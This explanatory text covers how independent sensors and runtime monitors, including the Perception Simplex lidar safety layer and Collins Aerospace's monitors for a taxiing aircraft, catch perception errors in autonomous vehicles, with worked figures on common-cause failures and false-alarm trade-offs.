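Two perception systems can be independent in some respects and identical in others, and the table lists four of these respects. Lidar, in the last row, measures distance with laser pulses.

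| What differs | Example | Error that the comparison can reveal | What both may still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Two teams program the same algorithm | A programming mistake | The algorithm and the readings |
| Model | Two networks with different structures | An object that only one network fails to recognise | The image and the training data |
| Sensor | Two cameras of the same type | A dirty lens or a broken cable | Darkness, glare and fog |
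| Physical principle | A camera and a lidar | An object that is too dark for the camera | Thick fog, power supply and clock |

The safety encoder in the maze experiment was a separate model, but it received the same images as the planner's encoder, so its information was not independent. *Towards Safe World Models* identifies shared representations and data as a source of failures that components have in common. It also states that a world model used to evaluate a controller provides good evidence only if it is sufficiently independent of that controller.

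A short calculation shows how much a small overlap matters. Suppose two detectors each miss one object in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object with probability 0.001², or one in a million. Now suppose 5% of each detector's misses have a cause that affects both. The probability that both miss an object becomes

$$0.05\times 0.001+(0.95\times 0.001)^2\approx 0.000051,$$

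or about 51 in a million. The shared cause accounts for 50 of the 51.

Adding a third detector of the same kind hardly helps if the shared cause affects all three, because the 50 joint misses in a million from that cause remain. Halving the share of misses with a common cause, from 5% to 2.5%, lowers the total to 26 in a million. To reduce joint misses, engineers should therefore look for a sensor with different weaknesses before adding another copy.

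Testing can reveal a strong dependence fairly quickly. Out of 100,000 objects, both detectors would miss about five with the 5% overlap, and most likely none if they were independent. But engineers would need to test about three million different objects without a joint miss to support a joint miss rate below one in a million at 95% confidence. Counting images instead of objects would exaggerate the evidence.

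### Perception Simplex

The most developed design with independent perception applies the Simplex idea to obstacle detection. In *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a complete self-driving system, Baidu's Apollo 5.0, drives the car using neural networks. A separate safety layer detects obstacles with a geometric lidar algorithm called Depth Clustering. The safety layer brakes if this algorithm finds an obstacle that the neural networks missed and that the car could hit within the time it needs to stop.

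The safety layer can be simple because it needs much less information than the driving system. It doesn't have to classify objects, since the car must not hit any of them. It needs an obstacle's height only to rule out things the car can pass beneath, such as overhead signs. Only overestimates of an obstacle's distance need a strict limit. Bansal and colleagues also reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In one, the software changed its classification of a pedestrian and then ignored the person.

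The algorithm works through each column of lidar points from the lowest laser beam upwards. It calculates the slope between each point and the one below it. On a flat road the slope is close to zero, and on the back of a car it is close to 90°. If the slope changes by more than 10°, the algorithm treats the point as part of an obstacle.

Because the lidar's beams are at fixed angles, Bansal and colleagues can calculate how tall an object must be for the algorithm to detect it at a given distance. For the lidar in Waymo's public data set, they found that this minimum height was below 0.5 m everywhere within its 75 m range. No comparable calculation exists for a neural network that processes images.

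This result leads to a speed limit. If *D* is the distance available for stopping, *b* the deceleration and *L* the computing delay, the highest safe speed is

$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{(bL)^2+2bD}-bL .$$

With the simulated lidar, braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the maximum safe speed for an obstacle 0.75 m tall is 17.7 m/s (64 km/h). At that speed, the car needs 21 m to stop. The lidar has a nominal range of 100 m, but the car has to plan with the much shorter distance at which the algorithm is certain to find the obstacle.

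#### Tests on recorded data and in simulation

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from the Waymo data. Of 98,224 labelled objects, 7,565 were at a suitable distance and posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. In 153 cases they judged that the label was larger than the object or in the wrong place, and in the remaining ten the algorithm had found the object but divided it into several pieces. They concluded that the algorithm had missed none of the 7,565 objects.

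If the 7,565 objects were independent, zero misses would support a miss rate below 0.04% with 95% confidence. The evidence is weaker than that because the count includes the same vehicle in successive frames. For example, all ten divided detections were of a single vehicle.

In a further set of 2,400 simulations, the car approached a vehicle in its path at up to 40 m/s, from distances of 10 to 100 m. In a third of the runs, the obstacle was deleted from the neural networks' output. These runs had the same outcomes as runs in which the car braked from the start when the speed was below the limit, but more collisions above it. Some starting points, such as 15 m/s from 10 m away, leave too little room for any brake to prevent a collision.

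The guarantee covers stationary obstacles above a minimum height. It assumes that every laser beam returns from the first solid object it meets and that the data are always fresh. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze shortens the lidar's range by a factor of 10 and dense fog by a factor of 100. In haze, the simulated car's lidar would have a range of 10 m, which would lower the speed limit to about 12 m/s. In dense fog, the range would be 1 m, but the lowest beam reaches the ground 3.9 m away, so the algorithm would have no ground point to start from and the guarantee would no longer apply. The car therefore needs a dependable way to measure visibility, which Bansal and colleagues leave to other work.

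### Monitors for a taxiing aircraft

Engineers at Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-equipment manufacturer, used several independent sources in a demonstration for the US defence research agency DARPA. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes an aircraft that taxis along a runway while a neural network estimates its distance from the centreline using camera images. Separate monitors estimate the same distance by conventional methods:

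| Monitor | How it estimates the distance | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the measured velocity over time | By default |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line by edge and pattern detection | If GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | If neither of the others is available |

A selector picks the monitor with the highest confidence, and another component commands the aircraft to taxi at normal speed, taxi slowly or stop. Slow taxiing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft stops on the runway less often.

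The engineers deliberately used badly trained networks to test the design. One, trained only on morning images, had to steer in the afternoon, when the light was different. Another, trained only on afternoon images, had to steer at noon. In both demonstrations the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer's presentation illustrates a workable design, but it gives no failure rates, so it doesn't show how reliable the design is.

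The three monitors use different physical principles but aren't fully independent. The vision monitor can reset the GPS monitor's position, and the inertial monitor takes its starting value from one of the other two. If the vision monitor mistakes another painted line for the centreline, the same error can spread to all three. The resets are useful because errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration becomes a position error of 4.5 m after 30 seconds and 18 m after a minute.

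A proof shows that the components that select a monitor and order the aircraft to slow or stop follow their specifications, but it doesn't cover the monitors' estimates. Cofer also asks whether engineers can always define monitors that are easier to verify than the network. A painted centreline is a favourable case because a conventional program can look for a line of known shape.

### Checking and correcting the input

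Some checks need no second sensor. A freshness check, for example, rejects readings that are too old. It is easy to verify, but it relies on an accurate timestamp. If a frozen camera keeps sending the same image with a new timestamp, every copy passes the check.

Freshness also matters when a filter compares sensors. If two correct distance sensors differ in delay by 0.2 seconds, their readings differ by 2 m when the distance is changing at 10 m/s. A filter that doesn't align the readings in time would report a fault that doesn't exist, or would need such a wide tolerance that it missed real faults.

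An out-of-distribution check estimates whether an input resembles the training data. The Collins Aerospace system uses one to decide when the aircraft may recover from a temporary slowdown or halt, while the position monitors are the main means of detecting danger. This division is sensible because whether an image looks familiar does not determine whether the resulting estimate is correct. If two states produce the same image, the check gives the same result in both, so the bound of Wan and colleagues also applies to the check.

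Runtime correction uses a perception system's known weaknesses to repair its output. For example, a method by Miao and colleagues made 33 of 45 unsafe runs safe by acting on the riskiest possible state. To find the possible states, they trained a Bayesian neural network on 5,000 pairs of true states and the perception network's estimates, collected in three hours of simulated driving under 20 kinds of weather. A Bayesian network draws its weights at random on each run, so repeated runs on the same estimate give different outputs, which together form the range of possible states.

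With the added caution, the corrected runs took on average only 2.8% longer than runs with the exact state. However, the correction network receives only the original networks' estimates, so it can learn that they are often wrong by a certain amount but can't recover details they left out. A lidar would have provided independent information about the distance to the vehicle ahead.

### The cost of a second perception system

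One objection to independent sensing is that the second system also makes mistakes. A lidar pulse can reflect off smoke or dust, which then looks like an obstacle. If the car brakes whenever either system reports an obstacle, it will brake for both systems' false alarms.

How much this matters depends on how the filter combines the reports. Suppose each detector misses one object in 1,000 and raises a false alarm in one of 1,000 decisions on an empty road. Suppose also that 5% of each kind of error have a cause common to all detectors. The possible rules then give:

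| Rule for braking | Missed objects per million | False alarms per million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two detectors reports an object | 51 | 1,949 |
| Both of two detectors report an object | 1,949 | 51 |
| At least two of three detectors report an object | 53 | 53 |

With two detectors, the designer has to choose which error to reduce. Braking on either report cuts misses by a factor of about 20 but nearly doubles the false alarms. At ten decisions a second, the car would brake unnecessarily every 51 seconds. A vote among three detectors reduces both errors, but the car would still brake unnecessarily about every half hour, which is far too often for a real car. A filter could wait for another report before braking, but at 10 m/s the car travels a metre during each tenth of a second of delay.

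The designs above limit the disruption from false detections in other ways. Perception Simplex brakes only for obstacles that the car could hit before stopping, so a false detection beside the road has no effect. Its proof covers missed obstacles rather than false detections, and the model used in the proof omits the algorithm's steps for reducing false detections. The taxiing aircraft can slow down instead of stopping, so a doubtful warning causes less disruption.

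False alarms can also be dangerous. A car that brakes hard when the road ahead is clear may be hit from behind, and a filter that treats every refusal as safe does not account for this risk. A second system can also cause harm by overwriting good data in the first, as a wrong position reset could in the aircraft. It is safer if the second system can only remove commands from the approved set, provided the fallback is safe in the current traffic.

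An additional sensor cannot make the best possible filter worse, because a filter can always ignore it. In the example with gaps of 10.5 and 11.5 m, a filter using a single sensor whose error has a standard deviation of 2 m accepts the unsafe command 78% of the time. Averaging that sensor with a second, independent one of the same quality lowers this to 72%. Replacing it with a sensor whose error has a standard deviation of 0.2 m lowers it to about one in 10,000. In all three cases, the filter refuses the safe command 10% of the time.
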